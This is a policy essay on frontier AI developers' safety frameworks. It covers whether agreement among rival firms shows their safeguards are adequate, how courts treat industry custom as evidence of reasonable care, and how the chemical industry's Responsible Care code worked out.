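| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

This is weaker confirmation than it appears. The index used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, although the panel did its own grading and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The two assessments are based on a common view of what a framework should contain, much as the companies' frameworks are.

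The other four companies have no framework. Z.ai (Zhipu.ai on the Seoul list) and Alibaba Cloud still got D-, partly because they had signed safety commitments and had dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI has a published framework but scored only one step above the best companies without one. Reviewers found that xAI named nobody with clear authority to decide and had no body to check compliance, so its thresholds were effectively not binding.

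The panel's criticisms of the stronger companies repeat several of SaferAI's. Few thresholds have numbers, outside oversight is weak, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisers. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also objected that no developer has to apply its framework strictly when competitors don't apply similar practices, and they feared a race to the bottom.

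The same index reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. In each case, the slowdown or pause would happen only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

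## When agreement among competing firms is evidence that a practice is adequate

The frameworks should resemble one another if the shared measures are sound, but also if the firms copied each other or kept only what every company would accept. The resemblance alone can't show which explanation is right, but it can still change the odds that the measures are adequate. By how much depends on how much more likely a firm is to adopt a practice when it is adequate than when it is not.

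### How much each adopter adds

Suppose an outsider thinks filters on a model's answers about biology are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. She also thinks a firm would adopt them with probability 0.9 if they were adequate and 0.6 if they weren't, because even inadequate filters catch some abuse and look responsible. These two probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI developers. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds that the filters are adequate by 1.5 for each firm that adopts them, provided the firms decide independently.

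| What the outsider learns | Odds that the filters are adequate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One firm adopted them | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Three firms adopted them independently | 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Twelve firms adopted them independently | 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1 | 99% |
| One firm adopted them and eleven copied it without checking | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Nine of twelve independent firms adopted them and three declined | 1.5⁹ ÷ 4³ ≈ 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
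| Most of twelve independent firms adopted them, number unknown | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The figure is also 77 per cent for twelve firms in three groups, if each group follows a leader and the leaders decide independently. Firms that copy without checking add no evidence, because they would have adopted the filters whether or not the filters were adequate.

In this example, a refusal is stronger evidence than an adoption. A firm declines adequate filters one time in ten and inadequate ones four times in ten, so one refusal cancels more than three adoptions, and three refusals would outweigh nine. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, but this is hardly evidence against thresholds, because the example's probabilities are invented and the other three companies may have been addressing a different problem. Still, a list of adopters is hard to interpret without knowing which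 firms considered a practice and turned it down. Knowing only that most of the twelve firms adopted the filters is no better evidence than knowing that one firm did, because a majority would adopt even inadequate filters about two times in three.

If firms would adopt the filters just as readily when they were inadequate, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and even a thousand adopters shouldn't change the outsider's confidence that the filters are adequate. The ratio can fall below 1 if adequate filters annoy customers and inadequate ones don't, because firms may then prefer the inadequate ones. In that case, each new adopter should make her less confident.

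Agreement is also much better at ruling out useless practices than at separating adequate practices from partly effective ones. Suppose a firm would adopt adequate filters with probability 0.9, partly effective ones with probability 0.85, and useless ones with probability 0.2. If twelve firms independently adopt the same filters, the evidence favours "adequate" over "useless" by about 69 million to 1, but "adequate" over "partly effective" by only about 2 to 1.

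### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

The jump from 60 to 99 per cent depends on independence, as does a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of eleven and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

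Voters can fail the independence condition even if they never speak to one another. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked under the same distractions, which tends to make them right or wrong together. Twelve safety teams could write their frameworks without any contact and still all make the same mistake if they had read the same study and it underestimated how much a chatbot helps a novice.

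An analyst can restore independence between votes by holding their common causes fixed, including the evidence the voters share. But when that evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, and a larger group is even more likely to be wrong. If the study that all twelve teams rely on has a one in ten chance of being misleading, adding more teams can't raise their majority's reliability much above 90 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible, and makes the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

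Perfect agreement can be less convincing than near agreement. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) used examples from archaeology, law and cryptography to show that a long run of supporting evidence can lower confidence if the whole process may have failed. They found that even a low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach.

Suppose the outsider now thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some common pressure, such as a government's request, would have made all twelve firms adopt the filters regardless of merit. If all twelve adopt them, she can be 86 per cent sure that the filters are adequate, instead of 99. If eleven adopt them and one declines, she can be 96 per cent sure, because the refusal rules out a pressure that would have bound all twelve. By this reasoning, the eleven frameworks with weight security could be slightly better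 evidence than the twelve with deployment mitigations, although real pressures are rarely strong enough to bind every firm.

### Following the firms that went first

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people can end up copying others and ignoring their own private information, even when they reason well from what they see.

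In a simple model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worth adopting. Each person gets a private hint, which is right more often than wrong, and sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. The first person follows her hint. If she adopts, the second person also adopts if his hint is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both have adopted, the third person should adopt even when her own hint is unfavourable, because the two earlier decisions outweigh it. Later people therefore can't infer her hint from her decision, so the fourth person and everyone after face the same choice she did. Economists call this an informational cascade.

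If the hints are right 75 per cent of the time, an outsider who sees two adoptions can be 81 per cent sure that adopting was correct, and seeing twelve in a row makes her no surer. Seeing twelve favourable hints instead of twelve decisions would have made her almost certain. When the hints are right only 60 per cent of the time, people settle on the wrong choice about 37 per cent of the time.

Information cascades form fastest when the best-informed person goes first, because everyone else then has good reason to defer to her. Something like this happened with the frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published first, and they had more experience with frontier models than Naver or G42. Later companies could reasonably defer to them, but agreement reached that way gave outsiders little new information.

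A cascade is also fragile, because it depends on a few early decisions, however many people have followed them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public hints would help when each hint is right 75 per cent of the time. The chance that people have settled on the correct choice by the thousandth decision rises from 81 to 86 per cent if one public hint appears per thousand decisions on average, and to 98 per cent if ten appear. Published test results and incident reports could serve as public hints about AI safeguards. Even the best-established frameworks tend to announce thresholds without explaining them, which gives other firms a decision to follow without any evidence to weigh.

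Real firms are less isolated than the people in the model, since they talk to one another and can study a rival's provision before borrowing it. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, challenges his general principle against counting the opinions of experts who don't judge independently. Careful copying also provides some evidence that a practice is adequate. Suppose eleven firms would each copy the first firm's filters with probability 0.95 if they were adequate and 0.85 if they weren't. Their copying then raises the outsider's confidence from 60 to about 84 per cent, which is still well short of 99.

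### Programs that failed together

Even firms that had never influenced one another might make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, which engineers proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is used. Some suggested that this would also make testing cheaper, because nobody would need to check whether an output was right if two versions agreed on it. An outsider who treats agreement among frameworks as proof of their soundness is making a similar inference.

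In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

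Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323, though by chance the two should have failed together less than once.

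About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact mathematics but not always on a computer, because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles at which they do. The student with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification or to contact between the students. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

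The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would extend to other software. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Each test required 241 separate results, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong answers. Supporters of the method objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method has since become more attractive because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

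The hardest step in writing a safety framework is estimating, from a model's test scores, the chance that someone actually builds a weapon. The experiment suggests that twelve careful companies would be most likely to make the same mistake at this step, whether or not they copied one another. It also suggests that a second company's agreement adds the most evidence on easier questions, such as whether to test a model at all.

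### When every firm skips a worthwhile precaution

So far the firms have been trying to find out whether a practice is adequate, but a firm's decision also depends on who would suffer if the practice failed. Suppose strict filters for Alder would cost its developer $10 million a year and avert an expected annual loss of $50 million, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Most of that loss would fall on strangers, and the developer would bear only a tenth of it, through damage to its own business. Because it would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million, the developer skips the filters. Its eleven rivals face the same figures and skip them too.

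The twelve firms didn't copy one another or misjudge the risk, yet they all agree on a practice that leaves the public worse off, since each could have averted a loss of 50 at a cost of 10. They would also agree on a cheaper, looser set of filters if one existed.

| Filters | Cost to the firm | Expected loss averted | Part of that loss the firm would bear | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to everyone |
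|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Strict | 10 | 50 | 5 | −5 | 40 |

Every firm adopts the loose filters, so an outsider who looks only at what the firms do sees unanimous support for filtering. The loose filters are worth having, but the firms' agreement is not evidence that they are enough, because each firm compared the cost with only its own share of the harm. If the firms bore a third of the loss instead of a tenth, all twelve would install the strict filters, although the danger to the public would be the same.

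### When competition makes agreement more telling

Competition makes agreement stronger evidence when it pushes firms to drop practices that don't work, as it can when a practice is expensive. A firm that pays for a useless precaution will lose ground to rivals that don't, so it has a strong reason to check whether the precaution is useful. Suppose each firm would adopt an expensive measure with probability 0.5 if it were adequate and 0.1 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and three independent adopters raise the outsider's confidence that the measure is adequate from 50 to 99 per cent, as much as twelve adopters of the cheap filters would.

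A firm's adoption of an expensive measure can still be misleading evidence, though. The measure has to add to that particular firm's costs. Amazon's detailed security commitments look expensive, but they largely describe what it already had. A firm may also pay for an expensive measure because it pleases a government, in which case adoption shows only that the firm thought the goodwill was worth the money.

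Agreement is also stronger evidence if customers or insurers can tell whether a practice works. A business that buys access to Alder may notice when an overcautious filter keeps its staff from getting useful answers, and will complain or leave. It's much less likely to notice that the filter would fail against a determined attacker. An insurer that had to pay for the resulting harm would have a reason to check, and could charge firms with weak filters more. In the earlier example, if an insurer raised the firm's share of the expected loss from a tenth to four tenths, the firm would gain 10 from the strict filters and only 8 from the loose ones. This only works for losses that firms would otherwise have to pay for, and only if insurers can tell good filters from bad ones.

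A third reason to trust agreement is that failures are frequent enough for firms to learn what works. An online shop that has 20 cases of payment fraud a year might install a new check and have 10 the next year. If fraud occurs at random, that year's figures favour the claim that the check halves fraud over the claim that it does nothing by about 21 to 1. Other shops will discover the same, and a check that every shop still uses after five years probably works. By contrast, firms learn almost nothing about their safeguards from a few years without an AI-assisted catastrophe. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't measure the failure rates of software that must almost never fail. They also concluded that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail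 independently at such low rates.

Users find jailbreaks all the time, so AI developers soon learn if a filter does nothing. But that feedback doesn't show them whether the filter would stop the rare attacker with the skill and patience to use what the model provides.

### Conditions for trusting a consensus

Philosophers have asked more generally when people who cannot check a claim themselves can infer that it is true because experts agree on it. Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that they can when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. They must first rule out luck, a shared bias, and a decision to present a united front. Leading American geneticists presented such a front in 1956, when they issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They did so partly because they worried that physicists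 would otherwise claim the subject as their own.

Miller sets three conditions. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and enough basic concepts to be agreeing on the same thing. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. The group must be socially diverse, so that its members don't all have the same interests and blind spots. He treats all three as matters of degree.

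His examples show why each is needed. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so governments could sign it while meaning different things. Doctors believed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was usually a bacterium. Several biases kept the mistake going. An eminent scientist seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology made it implausible, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would from one course of antibiotics. In Miller's third example, which is imaginary, many studies of different kinds find that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them.

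Miller does not require people to form their views in isolation. Large groups whose members divide the work and criticise one another often do better than individuals working alone. This counts in favour of AI firms sharing research through the Frontier Model Forum, as long as they challenge one another's results.

Commercial rivals need a slightly different list from scientists, because they choose practices partly for profit and because their practices may never face a real test. Four conditions follow from Miller's account and the arithmetic above:

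- **Same commitment.** The firms have agreed to the same thing, in terms precise enough that a firm could clearly fail to do it.
- **Separate grounds.** Several firms had their own evidence for the practice, or examined a borrowed practice closely enough that they would probably have rejected a bad one.
- **Enough at stake.** The firms would bear a substantial part of the harm if the practice failed, or people without a commercial interest in it have reached the same view.
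- **Informative failures.** The practice fails often enough, and visibly enough, for firms to learn that it is inadequate.

### How the frameworks compare

Capability thresholds do poorly on the first condition, because two companies that both have them could still reach opposite decisions about Alder. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" let companies agree on the wording while disagreeing about what it requires, much as "reproductive rights" did in Cairo.

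The twelve frameworks probably contain far fewer than twelve separate judgements, given METR's early proposal, the Seoul outline and the borrowings that followed. The exact number is unknown, but it is more than one, because Meta and xAI designed parts of their frameworks independently.

On the third condition, weight security is the strongest shared element. Theft of a model directly harms the firm that paid to train it, so the firm would want to protect the weights even if it cared nothing about catastrophes. But that incentive only covers the model's commercial value, and may be too weak to justify paying for protection against a hostile state. Agreement on deployment mitigations is less informative because the harm from a misused model falls mostly on people outside the firm. Commitments to stop development cost firms the most, so they would be the most persuasive if firms kept them,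 but companies have recently weakened these commitments.

All the shared elements are weakest on the fourth condition. Firms can learn about parts of their defences from thefts and jailbreaks, but there's no record of catastrophic misuse large enough to show whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

### Evidence that would settle each condition

An outside body could test whether firms have made the same commitment by sending each one the same full set of test results for a model like Alder, without naming its developer, and asking whether the model crossed the firm's threshold and what safeguards it would need. If ten of twelve firms gave the same answer, their thresholds would mean much the same thing in practice, even if worded differently, whereas a six-to-six split would mean that their frameworks agree on little more than having a threshold.

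To judge whether companies had separate grounds for adopting the same practice, a regulator would find it useful to see the reasoning they rarely publish, including dated early drafts, internal studies, the outside experts they consulted, and above all the provisions they considered and rejected. The regulator could also ask people who have never read a framework, such as aviation engineers or laboratory safety specialists, to design protections for Alder from scratch. If they arrived at the same safeguards and levels, copying would be a less likely explanation for the companies' agreement.

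Firms' behaviour when a safeguard becomes expensive would show how much they have at stake. Relevant records would include delayed releases, customers turned away, and security spending before any law required it. Firms keeping a safeguard after a competitor had dropped it would be particularly informative. It would also help to have the views of people who would lose money if a safeguard failed but gain nothing from selling the model. A large discount for strict filters from an insurer that had examined them would be better evidence than another developer adopting them.

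Testing the fourth condition requires a version of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Testers could try the same 10,000 attacks on several companies' filters and count the attacks that got through more than one. If two companies' filters each missed 1 attack in 100 and failed independently, about one attack would beat both. If 40 did, the companies would share a weakness that neither could discover from the fact that they had made the same choices. Repeating the test after each round of repairs would show whether the firms were learning. Such tests could measure the filters' common failures well, but they would not show how many real attackers could turn a successful attack on a filter into a weapon.

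## How courts treat industry custom as proof of reasonable care

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether a firm was careful enough, and the firm will often answer that it did what everyone in the trade does. In the United States and other common-law countries, most such cases fall under negligence. The injured person must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person would have taken in the same circumstances. Some scholars say a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, notes that this definition is debated. By that definition, the twelve firms in the previous section, which all skipped strict filters because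 most of the loss would fall on strangers, were negligent.

Industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do, is evidence of whether a particular firm took reasonable care, but judges have disagreed about how strong that evidence is.

### From a fixed test to a piece of evidence

Some judges once treated industry custom as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In 1890 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in a case about the death of a railway brakeman, called the ordinary usage of the business the "unbending test" of negligence. Under that test, employers could know in advance what the law required, and jurors who had never worked on a railway couldn't invent a stricter rule afterwards. In 1903 Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do, but that reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually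 meet it. The older view still survived for a while. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) cites decisions from 1917 and 1932 in which the federal appeals court in New York treated custom as controlling.

Later in 1932 the same court decided *The T.J. Hooper*, the case that law students now read on the subject. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two barges sank off New Jersey. The coal owners sued the barges, and the barge owner sued the tugs. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater, after the first of their masters received a morning weather report and saw his barometer falling. A radio report on the evening of 8 March had forecast stronger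 winds, but neither tug heard it because their only radio sets belonged to the crew and were out of order.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a working radio would have brought them a storm warning. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new, readily available equipment. He added that some precautions are so imperative that a firm has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else does.

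Hand didn't need to go that far. According to the opinion, as abridged in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand concluded that there was no custom at all. Because some owners had thought a radio necessary and others hadn't, he could simply say that the first group was right. A good set cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave the barges great protection.

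American courts now generally follow his broader statement. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, complying with custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, but it does not rule negligence out. Compliance shows that the person "has behaved in an ordinary way", according to a Restatement passage quoted by Open Casebook. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is likewise evidence of negligence but not proof. Firms are still entitled to present evidence of custom. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*, published by Justia, a school baseball player was hit by a foul ball in an unprotected part of a dugout. The Supreme Court of Iowa ordered further proceedings in 2017, partly because the trial judge had wrongly refused to let the school present evidence of custom.

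### The exception for doctors

Medicine has traditionally kept the older rule. A doctor is negligent if she falls short of what doctors in good standing ordinarily do, and the patient usually needs another doctor to testify about what that practice is. The rationale is that judges and jurors know too little medicine to set a standard themselves, and that the profession disciplines its own members.

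The best-known challenge to this rule is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case from Washington State. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for years before they found that she had glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. By then she had permanently lost much of her sight. A simple pressure test would have caught the disease earlier, but the doctors argued that their profession didn't routinely test patients under 40 because glaucoma was so rare at that age. The court put the rate at about one in 25,000. In an opinion by Justice Hunter, the state's Supreme Court relied on *The T.J. Hooper* and found the doctors negligent without leaving the question to a jury.

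Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling v. Carey* but worried that the court seemed to be blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. A court with one nearly blind patient in front of it is also badly placed to consider everyone else who would be tested. If the test cost $4 (an invented price), finding one case among 25,000 younger patients would cost $100,000, and many healthy people would have false alarms. The testing might still be worthwhile.

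The Washington legislature responded with a statute, but in *Gates v. Jensen* the same court held that reasonable prudence could still demand more than the profession's practice. Most other states did not follow Washington. The medical exception has weakened anyway, because the American Law Institute finished a new restatement on malpractice in 2024. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the restatement adopts the standard of a reasonable physician, which custom informs but does not determine.

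Few jurors could judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons knowledge without expert help, just as few could judge a medical treatment. Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have each suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like that for medicine. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whereas software engineers need no licence and no board can bar them from practising. Medical custom also rests on the experience of many practitioners who see how their patients fare, while the twelve frameworks come from firms that have mostly never seen the harm they are guarding against.

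*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI systems, suggests a "reasonable AI developer" standard, under which experts must use the skill they have. Developers would be held to a higher standard of care but would not get to define it, so courts would treat them more like tug owners than doctors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body that could bring them closer to a profession, but its members would be companies with products to sell.

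### Customers and strangers

Economists of law have defended custom more strongly than the courts do. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987), argued that judges should defer to custom when the likely victims do business with the firm, but not when they are strangers to it. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $50 a year and saves the barge owner $200 a year in expected losses. The barge owner would pay $100 more for a tug with a radio, so tug owners will install radios without being made to by judges. If most tugs still don't have radios, they probably aren't worth the money. Someone on shore whom a drifting barge might injure has no such bargain with the tug owners, so they will take little account of her safety when they settle on customary precautions.

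Epstein (1992), *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, is the best-known defence of custom. Epstein thought custom should normally settle what counts as reasonable care between parties to a contract, unless they have agreed otherwise. The barge owner had a towing contract with the tugs, so on this view Hand had no reason to look past the trade's practice. Epstein also disputed Hand's account of that practice. In the New York trial court's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), a tug master called by the tugs' owner testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and the trial judge found that their use was almost universal. Many of the sets belonged to the masters. Hand counted the owners who had supplied radios, whereas the trial judge counted the tugs that had them. On the trial judge's count the *Hooper* had fallen below custom, and Hand's court could have held its owner liable without criticising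 the trade.

If Epstein is right about the facts, custom gave the right answer in the most famous case against deferring to it. The rule against deferring to custom could still be sound, but it would lose its best example of judges seeing a danger that a whole industry had missed. Solomon, who writes on the role of juries, prefers a middle position in which courts would presume that custom and other signs of social norms show what reasonable care is, unless the other side rebuts the presumption.

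The same AI product can harm both kinds of victim. A company that buys access to Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can compare suppliers and negotiate terms. A person who dies because a stranger used Alder to make a weapon never dealt with its developer. Frontier safety frameworks mainly concern harm to people in the second position, where the economic case for deferring to custom is weakest, for reasons Landes and Posner would accept. A consumer who uses a chatbot is somewhere in between. He has a contract, but he can't inspect the safeguards and rarely reads the terms, so his choices put little pressure on the developer to improve either.

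### The shared safeguards as evidence

A plaintiff could cite the elements the frameworks share as evidence of custom against a developer that falls short of them. Suppose Alder's developer released it with no deployment mitigations, and someone used it in an attack. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include such mitigations, so their absence would look like a departure from custom. CNAS's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), an article on Lawfare, observed that best practices for AI safety were emerging and that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented customs as strong evidence of negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further, describing red-teaming, risk analysis and outside auditing as already creating a baseline for other companies.

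The plaintiff would face two difficulties. First, custom is what firms do, and the frameworks are only evidence of what firms say they will do, so she would need testimony or records from inside other companies. Second, a custom of having filters doesn't establish how good the filters must be, so a developer with weak filters could say that it followed the custom too.

A plaintiff might do better with Hand's narrower reasoning, under which a court can require a precaution that is not customary if some firms have adopted it and were right to. The gap that Stelling and colleagues found between the median framework and the peer ceiling is in effect a list of such precautions, including G42's yearly external audits. But a tug owner in 1928 could easily see what a radio was for, and the masters who had heard a forecast were safe in harbour. Nobody has comparable evidence that a yearly audit prevents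 misuse. The plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury, which is easier for a filter than for an audit.

A developer could use the same material in its defence by showing that it did what its competitors did. Courts would usually admit this in a negligence case, but Hurwitz and Lu doubt that it would carry much weight. Custom is persuasive because it reflects what a trade has learned from experience, and people working with a new technology have had little time to gain any. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that compliance almost never settled a case. They warn that the sample is not comprehensive, and they drafted that part of the article with ChatGPT before revising it, so the survey is better evidence of the general pattern than of any one decision.

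The cases they collected suggest other limits:

- **Who wrote the standard.** One court gave weight to an ISO standard because of the process behind it. Another noted doubts about whether a standards committee represented a broad cross-section of interests. An AI standard written by three leading developers would invite the same doubts.
- **When it appeared.** A standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry knew in 1974, but courts have let plaintiffs use later standards to show that a safer design was feasible. A safeguard that a developer once promised and then dropped might be useful in the same way, since the developer had evidently thought it feasible.
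- **Which kind of claim it is.** If a court treats AI models as products, a plaintiff may be able to sue over a defective design instead of careless conduct. Pennsylvania does not allow manufacturers to defend a design by showing that it met industry standards. Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

A relative-risk clause would be a poor defence against a claim of carelessness. A developer that loosens its filters because a competitor's are loose is arguing that the industry sets its own standard of care, an argument Hand rejected. The clause may help on causation, since the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used the competitor's model. A developer could also argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only for sophisticated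 jailbreaks, so that developers couldn't benefit from weak safeguards.

### A company's own framework in court

A published framework can also be evidence against the company that wrote it. A company cannot easily claim that a biological weapon attack was unforeseeable when its own framework describes one and sets a threshold for it. *Operational Agency* notes that internal safety reports and risk analyses are well established as evidence of what a company knew or could foresee. It compares them to the tugs' radios in *The T.J. Hooper* and argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on what they show.

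Courts can also consider whether a company broke its own safety rules. In 2006 the highest court in Massachusetts considered a case in which a truck without the back-up alarm required by the trucking company's safety policy reversed into a police officer and killed him. The court treated the policy as evidence of what reasonable care required, though not as a legal standard in itself. Hurwitz and Lu cite the case to show that departing from one's own safety practice may show negligence if the departure increases risk. If Alder's framework required a test before release and its developer skipped it, a plaintiff would have a similar argument.

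A framework doesn't automatically create a legal duty. When plaintiffs argue that a company took on a duty by announcing a policy, courts usually look for evidence that someone relied on the policy or that the company's conduct increased the risk. A stranger hurt in an attack has probably never heard of the framework. Wording such as "may consider" also makes it hard for her to show that the company broke a commitment. A customer who bought access because of the company's safety claims might have a better case by suing for misrepresentation.

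Together these rules penalise candour, because a developer that studies a danger closely and publishes precise commitments gives future plaintiffs more evidence than one that looks less closely and writes vaguely. Plaintiffs can use its research to prove that it knew about the danger, and they can check its conduct against its published promises. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability in frontier AI, but for this reason he calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse". He concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need to make sure that developers investigate and reduce these risks beforehand.

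### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether the shared elements of the frameworks amount to industry custom, or whether following one shows reasonable care. The suits that Ramakrishnan lists, filed up to January 2026, mostly concern harm to chatbot users and people close to them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son had killed himself after becoming dependent on a role-playing chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her negligence claim proceed. According to Fathom's summary, the claim rested on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. The parties to this case and four related ones agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what a careful developer would have done.

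Corporate Compliance Insights predicts that courts will base the standard of care on industry practices, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, because the United States has no single federal benchmark. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues, however, that norms around AI are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways.

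The closest example so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla wanted to cite an industry standard that classifies driving systems by how much supervision they need. The judge allowed it over the plaintiffs' objection, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

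## How shared safety codes performed in other industries

Courts seldom have figures showing whether an industry's customary precautions worked, but such figures exist for a few industries. The chemical industry's are especially useful because researchers could compare firms that joined its safety code with firms that didn't.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member company had to adopt.

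The chemical industry's Responsible Care code resembled today's frontier safety frameworks in several ways. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with over 100 management practices but no limits on what a plant could emit. Each firm chose its own targets, and a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

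King and Lenox thought such a code might still work, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and firms could learn from one another at the association's many meetings. But a shared code also makes good and bad firms harder to tell apart. A heavy polluter could join for the reputation and do little else. If sued, it could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

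To see which effect was stronger, King and Lenox used a federal database of plants' yearly reports of their toxic emissions. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The members, 130 firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They also compared each plant's emissions with the typical level for its size and line of business.

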